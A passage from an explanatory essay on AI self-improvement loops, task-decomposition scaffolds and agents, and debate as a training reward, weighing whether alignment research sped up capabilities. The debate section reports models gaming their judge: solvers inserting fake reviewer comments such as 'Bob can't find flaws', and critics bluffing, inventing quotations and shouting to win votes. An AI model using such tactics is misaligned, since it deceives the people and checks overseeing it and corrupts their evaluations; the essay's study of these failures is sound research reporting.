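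STaR's addition experiment used numbers with up to five digits. The model initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round of training raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, it answered 89.5% of all the problems correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without reasoning. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, STaR raised accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as that of a model thirty times larger trained directly on the answers.

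This loop also stalls if the model fails every remaining problem, because it gets no new examples to train on. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then training the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. With hints, the model learned sums of several lengths at once. Without them, it generally did poorly on longer sums until it had mastered those one digit shorter, much like the imaginary model adding lists. With GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the loop never got started, even on arithmetic.

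Checking answers against the key also lets some bad reasoning into the training data, because it tests only the final answer. On a test with five choices, even a random guess is right 20% of the time.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, scaled up this kind of training at Google DeepMind. Their method, ReST-EM, simplifies an earlier one called ReST (reinforced self-training). The model produced 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, and the loop kept up to ten correct ones for training. Test accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for a larger one. Training on the model's own solutions improved it more than training on human solutions, even when the researchers used only one solution per problem from each source.

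In mathematics, most of the improvement came in the first round of the loop. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, against 41.9% for three ordinary rounds, so repetition itself added less than two points. In programming, the second round made the model worse, probably because it overfit to a small set of training problems.

From here it is a short step to the reasoning models that developers train by RLVR. Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In symbols, each attempt pushes the model in the direction

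1(answer is correct) × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question),

where the gradient ∇ log p is the change that makes the same attempt more likely in future. A wrong answer multiplies it by zero, which has the same effect as throwing the attempt away. As Singh and colleagues explain, the main difference from standard reinforcement learning is timing. Their loop collects a large batch of attempts before it updates the model, while standard methods keep updating the model and sampling from the latest version. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) takes the core idea of STaR, sampling reasoning and verifying it, and extends it to longer reasoning that includes the search for a solution.

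Other researchers have kept the distillation step without using an answer key. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) used techniques that make a model do extra thinking before it answers. One of them, Branch-Solve-Merge, splits a task into parts, solves each part and merges the results. They then trained the model to give the improved answer immediately. This amounts to a single round of amplification and distillation, with the model itself doing H's job. For several of the techniques, Yu and colleagues found that the new direct answers were better than the old ones and took less computation than thinking at length. But the method failed for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*. Some thinking apparently can't be compressed into a single pass, at least by the models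 of 2024, and the amplification loop needs that compression in every round.

### Self-improvement loops in 2026

These loops have since become a standard part of training language models, and most of the successful ones still have a checker. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds self-improvement most powerful where a developer can easily verify outputs. Repeated self-distillation with no new information also produces gains, but only up to a point. Some systems now build part of the checker themselves. CURE, for example, learns to write programs and their tests together, without correct programs to learn from. Its reward is based on the results of running the programs against the tests.

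Researchers disagree about how far such loops can go. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the most advanced ones, in which a model also invents its own tasks, as "enabling unbounded self-improvement without human-labeled data". *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests there is a limit, at least for a fixed set of tasks. As a model improves, more of its attempts pass the checker, which gives it more data and improves it further. The same feedback explains why progress eventually levels off. Liu, Dong and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, moving from easy tasks to hard ones works better than a fixed mixture, which fits the results of both the 2018 amplification experiments and STaR. The plateau that Singh and colleagues found is further evidence for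 a limit, though a model that can invent useful new problems might delay a plateau for a long time.

A separate line of work trains models without an outside check on their answers. In one version that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model itself assigns to it, so training makes likely answers likelier. This should reduce occasional slips in a model that usually adds correctly, but if the model confidently forgets to carry a digit, training will entrench the mistake. The model can become more consistent in using what it already knows, but the reward contains no new information about whether an answer is true.

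Amplification was meant to supply that information for fuzzy tasks. Of the language-model methods described here, Branch-Solve-Merge with distillation comes closest to doing so, but Yu and colleagues' results cover only one round of it.

### Did the later loops come from amplification?

The dates make it unlikely that developers got the basic loop from amplification. Anthony and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2017, after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared. The two groups therefore seem to have reached expert iteration independently, and both papers were public a year before the amplification experiments. Christiano's idea may be older than either paper, since *Capability amplification* acknowledges a 2015 grant and he used the term as an established one in an October 2017 post. But Christiano has said that training would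 quite likely take this form even if people never read anything he wrote, citing the near-simultaneous appearance of AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration as evidence.

Citations suggest the same thing. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, and Singh and colleagues compare their method with expert iteration and STaR at some length. Neither group cites the amplification paper. *RL-STaR* (2024) traces a family of methods back to STaR, including versions that train a separate verifier or work on formal proofs. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) and *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) both cite Singh and colleagues, while *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), an analysis of 54 self-improvement runs, cites the AlphaGo Zero paper.

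Citations are an incomplete record of influence. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI when they published the amplification paper, and ideas can spread through a company without being cited. Laboratories also keep much of their training secret. Even so, someone who had never heard of amplification could have built every checked loop described here from expert iteration, a language model and an answer key, so the capability externality of amplification research through this route looks small.

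There is better evidence that alignment research borrowed from capabilities research. Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a "nice proof-of-concept" for his alignment strategy and suggested that a good amplification method could go directly into its architecture. A year later, Christiano and colleagues built their method on the Transformer, which Google researchers had developed for translation. They stabilised it by averaging recent versions of the model, much as Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, does.

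## Task decomposition and the design of AI agents

A scaffold uses only the first of amplification's two steps, splitting up a question and combining the answers, so its developer doesn't have to train a model. AI agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal over many steps using software tools, depend on scaffolds. If their designers got the idea of splitting up tasks from oversight research, that research has had a much larger capability externality than one would estimate from the training loop alone.

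### How scaffolds split up tasks

A basic scaffold is a short program that can call itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one for summarising a large codebase. The program counts the text's tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If the text fits into one call, the program has the model summarise it. Otherwise it splits the text and runs itself on each piece, splitting again any piece that is still too long. It then has the model merge the results.

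OpenAI used this method on books in 2021. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, shows how the process worked on *Romeo and Juliet*, which has 25,433 words. The model first wrote 72 summaries of short sections, totaling 5,809 words. It condensed these into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and then into a final summary of 116 words. A reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the levels to the scenes it came from.

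People decided in advance how that system would split the text, but in an agent the model usually splits the task itself. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs that appeared in spring 2023, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. According to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an online post from that April, the model breaks a goal into subtasks and works on them, sometimes by calling other software. It also selects the next subtask, assesses when each one is good enough, and keeps checking its progress towards the goal.

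This closely resembles factored cognition, except that each of Ought's workers saw little or nothing beyond their own small task. This restriction, which most agents lack, makes each step easy to check. Suppose a worker reads one paragraph of a medical paper and reports whether it mentions a placebo. A checker only has to read the same paragraph. If the worker has instead read forty papers and a log of all the system's actions so far, checking the same answer could take all day.

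Agent designers generally give each model call whatever context seems helpful. AutoGPT, for example, searched its record of past steps and added up to 2,500 tokens of the most closely related text to the model's prompt. A commenter on the April 2023 post thought this could make the program more erratic, because the wrong 2,500 tokens might outweigh the original instructions.

Some newer designs isolate their workers again to improve performance. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. In the paper's notation, x is everything the system has written so far, and Π(x) is the part that the model reads at its next step. In an ordinary conversation, Π(x) is all of x, while in the recursive model it is only the text of the current subproblem. Other choices of Π give the model just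 the most recent text, or passages retrieved by a search. In these terms, Ought chose Π so that people could check each step, while agent designers choose it to get good answers, though the two aims sometimes lead to the same design.

### Why smaller steps can help

Splitting a task can help a model that already has all the knowledge it needs. Models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it fits in the context window, and splitting the task shortens the input. Engineers call this loss of accuracy context rot. Splitting can also help because models often fail to combine things they know. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a model that could answer every subquestion of a question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model write out and answer the subquestions first reduced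 this gap.

Small steps also make mistakes easier to correct. As with the lists of numbers, errors build up: a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Now suppose the scaffold tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which happens with probability

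3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The error per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time. The model is the same, but the system makes three times as many calls to it. Unlike a checker, the vote doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

Voting helps here only because the scaffold applies it to small steps. If the scaffold ran the entire task three times and compared the final results, at least two results would be right only about 30% of the time, which is less often than a single run would be right.

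The calculation assumes that the three tries fail independently, but copies of the same model often make the same mistake, for instance because an instruction is ambiguous or because they all learned the same falsehood. In the worst case, the 1% average error comes from one step in every hundred that the model always gets wrong, so all three tries fail at that step and the task never succeeds. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers agree, which is simple for a move in a puzzle but hard for a paragraph of analysis.

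Some tasks may not split into easy steps. *AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 summary of part of a course on AI safety, describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs whom strong players helped to coordinate. It takes this as a sign that good judgement can matter more than many people working in parallel, and also doubts that any arrangement of calls to GPT-2 would beat its successor GPT-3. One chess game is weak evidence, but the comparison between models illustrates that a scaffold needs workers who can do the individual steps.

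### Book summaries and medical papers

OpenAI and Ought both built working decomposition systems for the sake of oversight before AutoGPT existed. OpenAI's system summarised books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model on a task that people find slow to judge. Someone rating a summary of a novel would normally have to read the novel, but a rater who has the model's summaries of each part can judge how well the higher-level summary combines them. Wu and colleagues collected example summaries and comparisons from people in this way and used them to train GPT-3.

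The resulting summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written ones. OpenAI reported the best results up to then on BookSum, a test of book-length summarisation. A separate model that read only the summaries also answered questions about the books well.

This was a capability gain as well as an experiment in oversight. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, less than a tenth of *Romeo and Juliet*, so no amount of training would have let it summarise the play in one call. Much of the improvement came from getting around this limit. Even if the model could have read long books whole, raters would still have needed help with them.

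Ought built a system that answered questions about research papers for its research assistant, Elicit. Reppert and colleagues started with a simple way of splitting each question and ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers. They then used ICE, a free tool they had built, to search the record of model calls for the step that had failed. They split that step further or rewrote its prompt, and tried again.

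| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

In the placebo task, the original program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked the model to answer from that paragraph alone. In one test, it wrongly concluded that 14 of the 48 trials had no placebo, and in every case it had missed the paragraph that most clearly indicated there was one. The new program asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on whether there was a placebo from 71% to 98%.

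Reppert and colleagues had also tried to copy how a careful reader reasons. Their program listed the groups in each trial, described each one and asked whether any looked like a placebo group, but these steps contributed almost nothing. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same test, though only 10% when it had to describe the placebo. The description test had just 20 trials, so the rise from 25% to 65% means 13 correct answers instead of five.

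Most of the benefit came from giving the model the right text. When the task was to assess how well participants kept to the treatment, choosing the right paragraphs by hand would have raised the original program's accuracy from 53% to 77%, higher than the final version achieved. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions mostly helped the model make better use of long documents.

Ought wanted these gains for safety reasons. It preferred systems whose reasoning people could inspect step by step to systems trained only on final results. Decomposed systems were ahead at the time because models were weak, but Ought expected training on results to "eventually crush" them in performance unless someone built better tools. Christiano made the same competitiveness argument for amplification. Ought intended the improvement in capability and hoped other developers would copy the method.

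### A million steps without a mistake

The most extreme test of task decomposition so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Leading reasoning models that wrote out the solution alone did well with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

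In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move to a separate model call. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The scaffold collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the new position to the next call. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The system made every move correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning.

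Meyerson and colleagues also worked out how reliable such a system should be. Let p be the chance that one call gets a move right, k the lead an answer needs, and s the number of steps. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, the chance of completing the whole task is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a model that is 99% accurate on each step, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, while requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

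Larger steps quickly become too expensive because a long answer is rarely correct throughout. At 99% accuracy per move, the cost formula implies that asking each call for 100 moves would make the whole solution about 2.7 times as expensive, and asking for 1,000 moves would make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

The assumption of independence held fairly well, but not completely. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than the theory predicted, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long answers helped, because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

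Nearly all the improvement here came from splitting and voting, since the model was small and cheap. But the task was unusually easy to split. Every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve it too. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. They also got promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that generates its own way of splitting the problem. Planning a transit system would be much harder, because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps and two good answers would rarely match.

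### How much of the gain comes from splitting

To measure what splitting a task adds, researchers need to compare the same model with and without it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes close to this comparison. Its scaffold stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the input's length and opening. The model writes code to search and divide the input, and it can call another model on any piece, any number of times. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which the model could write code but couldn't make these calls, which shows how much the calls contributed.

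Their tests covered four kinds of long-input problem. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every line of a long list and then count the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to compare nearly every pair of entries. The scores below are percentages for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the extra calls.

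| Test | GPT-5 alone | With code, no extra calls | With code and one level of calls | With code and three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Extra calls made little difference on the first two tests. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents totaled at least six million tokens and the model can accept only 272,000. When it could search the documents with code, it scored 88%, and the extra calls added three points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% when the researchers put the documents in a file for it to search.

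The extra calls mattered much more when the model had to judge the meaning of nearly every line. Code alone lowered GPT-5's score on OOLONG, and adding calls raised it by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell back on searching for keywords in such tasks when it had no extra calls. Ought's keyword search had the same weakness when the task was to describe a placebo. The tests were small, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

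A better model cannot explain these gains, because the main model was the same throughout and its helpers were weaker. Higher spending explains at most some of them. One level of calls roughly tripled the average cost of an OOLONG question, from $0.14 to $0.43. But on OOLONG-Pairs, the recursive system scored 58% at $0.33 per question, while a rival agent that could also make extra calls, but had to read the whole input directly, scored 28.4% at $1.11. Evidently, the number of calls is not the only thing that matters, and the way a system uses them does too.

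Choosing a good way to divide a problem can matter just as much. On LongCoT-Mini, a test of long chains of connected problems, the scaffold raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Hints from the researchers about how to divide the problems raised it further, to 65.6%. In mathematics, the scaffold cut the score from 26% to 5.6% without hints, but raised it to 32% with them. Christiano and colleagues left this part of amplification to the human H, and these results suggest that people could still contribute to it.

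Weaker models gain less from recursive calls and can even do worse with them. Qwen3-Coder scored 66% on CodeQA with code alone, 56% with one level of calls and 44% with three. It made more programming errors than GPT-5, and each added level was another point where an error could spoil the result. Zhang and colleagues had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making thousands of calls for basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken formatting and far higher token use.

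Better models can make a particular scaffold unnecessary. OpenAI needed 80 summaries to cover *Romeo and Juliet* with GPT-3, but the whole play fits into a single call to GPT-5. Splitting up tasks is still useful because people keep giving models longer and more complicated work. A scaffold can also make up for a weaker model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that GPT-5-mini with recursive calls beat plain GPT-5 on difficult long-document tests, at a lower cost per question.

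Training may make task splitting even more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 1,000 examples of a large model using their scaffold. Its scores with the scaffold rose by a median of 28%, although the examples came from unrelated tasks. This training teaches the model to manage the splitting, whereas amplification's distillation step trains a model to perform tasks without splitting them.

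### Did agent builders get the idea from safety research?

*AGISF Week 4* presents several well-known language-model techniques as instances of amplification. One is least-to-most prompting, a 2022 method in which a model breaks a problem into easier subproblems and solves them in order, using each answer to help with the next. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The same summary presents AlphaZero as an example of iterated distillation and amplification, though that line of work clearly did not come from the amplification paper. The case that amplification research influenced least-to-most prompting and AutoGPT rests mainly on this kind of resemblance.

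Citations give firmer evidence about some other systems. Zhang and colleagues cite the book-summary paper as an example of a task-specific method, and cite nothing else by Ought or about amplification. One of them, Omar Khattab, had already published a system in 2021 that answered complicated questions by searching documents repeatedly. Meyerson and colleagues cite no work on factored cognition or amplification. They compare their design with error-correcting codes and microservices, a common way of building large software systems from small independent programs.

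Reppert and colleagues cite many others who were splitting tasks for language models. Their January 2023 list of more than thirty related works includes Decomposed Prompting, a general method for handing subtasks to specialised prompts, and LangChain, a popular library for chaining model calls. They also note that engineers had long built language software as a series of separate steps. Ought was therefore one of many groups working on task decomposition, and the others had ordinary commercial and scientific reasons to continue without it.

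Some influence may still have gone uncited, since the book-summary team included Christiano and worked at OpenAI. A commenter on the April 2023 post recalled talking to a researcher at a major AI company before OpenAI released its first GPT model. That researcher reportedly wanted to work on language models because systems that take goals and reason in plain English might be easier to align. If many researchers thought this way, safety arguments may have contributed more to language models than to any scaffold, though the evidence for this is a single second-hand account.

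Meyerson and colleagues make a safety argument much like Ought's. They suggest that because each call in their system has a narrow purpose and receives very little information, people could audit and contain it more easily, and the calls would be less able to work together towards something harmful. They seem to have reached this argument after choosing the design for its reliability, which makes it more plausible that others would have found the design without any interest in oversight.

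### Could silence have delayed agents?

After AutoGPT appeared, several people commenting on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wrote that they had expected such programs. One had "never said it out loud to avoid acceleration". The post's author had also kept quiet about the possibility of running language models in a loop like this. Another commenter had discussed it openly many times.

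Their silence probably had very little effect. According to the post, BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. Ought and Christiano had been describing similar arrangements for years, but both programs appeared within weeks of GPT-4's release. This timing suggests that useful agents required a good enough model. Once one was available, thousands of programmers could try the idea, and a few cautious people could not have stopped them all.

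The idea can seem more obvious in hindsight than it was. The post's author had expected agents of some kind but was still surprised by how little effort they took. The early programs also worked badly. One user found that they went off track even when writing blog posts from a list, and realised how much a person normally corrects a model during a conversation. Making the basic loop useful took a lot more engineering, and withholding those details might have slowed other developers somewhat more.

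Even so, safety researchers had only a small part of that practical knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that many startups were already trying to improve agents and investors were eager to fund them. Ought probably contributed by making some useful tools available a little sooner. The book summariser may have contributed less, since its most obvious practical benefit was letting a model with a very short memory handle long texts, and newer models soon removed that limit.

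## Debate as a training reward

Unlike a scaffold, which gets more out of a model without changing it, debate training changes the model itself, so the model keeps what it learns when the critic and judge are removed. Kenton and colleagues offer the best evidence so far on how much a model can gain this way. They trained a capable model to find its own answers to problems it often got wrong, whereas earlier experiments mostly left the debaters untrained or told them which answer to defend.

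### One training step

The model being trained was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

The model first acts as the solver (called the generator in the paper). It reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Its prompt includes a warning that an opponent will look for errors and that the judge may be less capable than the solver. The same model then acts as the critic under a different prompt. It sees the problem and the written solution but not the solver's private reasoning. The critic also reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

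The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, because a language model can reach different verdicts on the same text. The two roles split the reward according to the votes.

The training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same turn, so for each problem it randomly picks either the solver's turn or the critic's. On the solver's turn, the model writes several solutions, and each goes through its own critique and vote. If three solutions win eight, six and two of the eight votes, their rewards are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so training makes solutions like the first more likely and solutions like the last less likely. On the critic's turn, the solution stays fixed and the model writes several critiques of it. A critique that leaves the solver with two votes earns 0.75, and one that leaves it with all eight earns 0. Both roles share one set of weights, so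 the same model learns both to solve problems and to attack solutions.

The answer key served only to measure accuracy and to train the RLVR model for comparison.

### How much the critic added

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues treat the answer key as a rough ceiling and ask how much of the distance to it debate covers:

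(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, when they tend to be right or wrong together.

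With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak, but with a critic it levelled off. In mathematics, a developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaked, but without one, developers can't tell when the peak has passed. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore more useful in practice than the two-point difference suggests.

To see why accuracy fell, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

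MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it approves and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation is 0.63. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might approve 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.96, but the correlation would drop to 0.20, making the reward a much weaker indicator of which solutions are correct. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

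Without a critic, the solver found crude ways to win, such as inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the same training.

One problem from late in training concerns a secretary's in-box. A boss adds nine letters to the pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon? The solver answered 2⁷ = 128, because each of the first seven letters might or might not still be in the pile. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it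 when the secretary is partway through the pile. The solver followed its answer with imaginary reviews, including a note that "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge approved the answer. Bob was the critic's name in the experiment, but that run had no critic.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, which only helped the solver learn the judge's preferences faster. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

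Debate also has drawbacks. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, the size of each update, to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, so the model took longer to reach its peak. The two roles may also interfere with each other when they share weights, and giving each its own weights would double the memory required. But training for longer with the judge alone would not give the same benefit, because accuracy under that method was already falling by then.

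### What the critics learned to do

The critic learned some of what its designers wanted. In one problem, the solver minimised an expression by setting a sum to its lowest apparent value. The critic pointed out that the sum could not take that value, because the resulting equation would have only one real root and the problem required three. The judge checked this and correctly ruled against the solver. In general, the critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these criticisms convincing.

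It also learned to raise trivial objections about supposed ambiguities in the wording, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. These sometimes won it a vote or two, but rarely a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did. It was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against the solver, and its behaviour came to follow the reward. Kenton and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they prompted it simply to make the strongest case against the solution.

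In a post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues describe a critic that used bold type and capital letters to insist that the judge must reject a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, which they regard as judge hacking. The critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it responds, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every exchange. This left the solver little to learn from the verdicts, and its accuracy collapsed.

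The word limit fixed this, but it also prevents the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. Their positive result therefore applies to a game they had to balance by hand, and a stronger critic or a different judge might upset that balance.

They contrast their work with an experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time, in which the critic got further out of control. That team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The model could already solve most of these, so they limited each of its turns to 768 tokens. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, served as judge. Training with debate raised accuracy on held-out problems to a level between the results of training with the judge alone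 and training with the answer key, as the team had hoped.

Meanwhile the judge got worse, and after about 50 training steps it was rejecting many more correct solutions than before. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

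The solver probably kept improving under such a judge because the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is far too harsh, but correct solutions still score above average, so training still favours them. The signal disappears only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, as it would if the critic always won.

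The team ran each version once, with a single random seed, so luck could account for some of the differences. The team had also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. When Qwen3-30B itself served as judge, debate showed no clear advantage, probably because that judge was almost always right from the start. But the experiment cost about $250 for 100 training steps, so many other developers could afford to repeat it.

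Kenton and colleagues saw similar tactics when they deliberately weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver was allowed to reply, the weakened judge trained it to nearly the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved without replies. The solver's solutions improved even though the debate became less honest, with replies full of capital letters and accusations.

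Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about dishonest critics in principle. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they use only the solver's first turn after deployment. But this turn comes from the same weights that learned to bluff, and whether this makes the finished model better at persuading people is a separate question.

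### Whether the critic needs training

In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the critic improves alongside its opponent, which distinguishes debate from an ordinary second opinion. If an untrained critic works as well, a developer could get most of the benefit by adding one model call to an existing grading system. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models.

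Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, more than 50,000 texts in all, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model judged the exchanges. The researchers then imitated the effect of training by best-of-n selection, which means drawing n texts at random and keeping the one the judge prefers. If there are N texts, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best, the chance of ending up with the text ranked k is

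(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Training would similarly make such a solution more common. The researchers could also select the critiques that harmed the solver most. They could therefore strengthen the solver and the critic separately, which is difficult in real training.

The experiments used 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary, unselected critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs. Giving the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used did not produce the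 same gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy. The estimates became noisier as selection got stronger and could have hidden a small benefit, so Arcadia Alignment's researchers do not conclude that training the critic is pointless. The questions may also have been too easy to need a better critic. A commenter's follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them, but that choosing the most damaging one usually added little.

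Results for individual questions were more varied. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they found an input on which the program failed. One of these problems was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The solver had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it was given. A weak critic tried a centre with two points attached, calculated an answer of 6, and noted that this matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

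The true answer for that case is 5, because reaching the first point takes one step, returning to the centre takes another, and reaching the second point from there takes three more on average. The formula was therefore wrong, and the stronger critic was right to attack it, but the critic's own arithmetic was wrong too. The judge gave the right verdict without a sound reason, and a judge like this could just as easily accept a false counterexample to a correct program.

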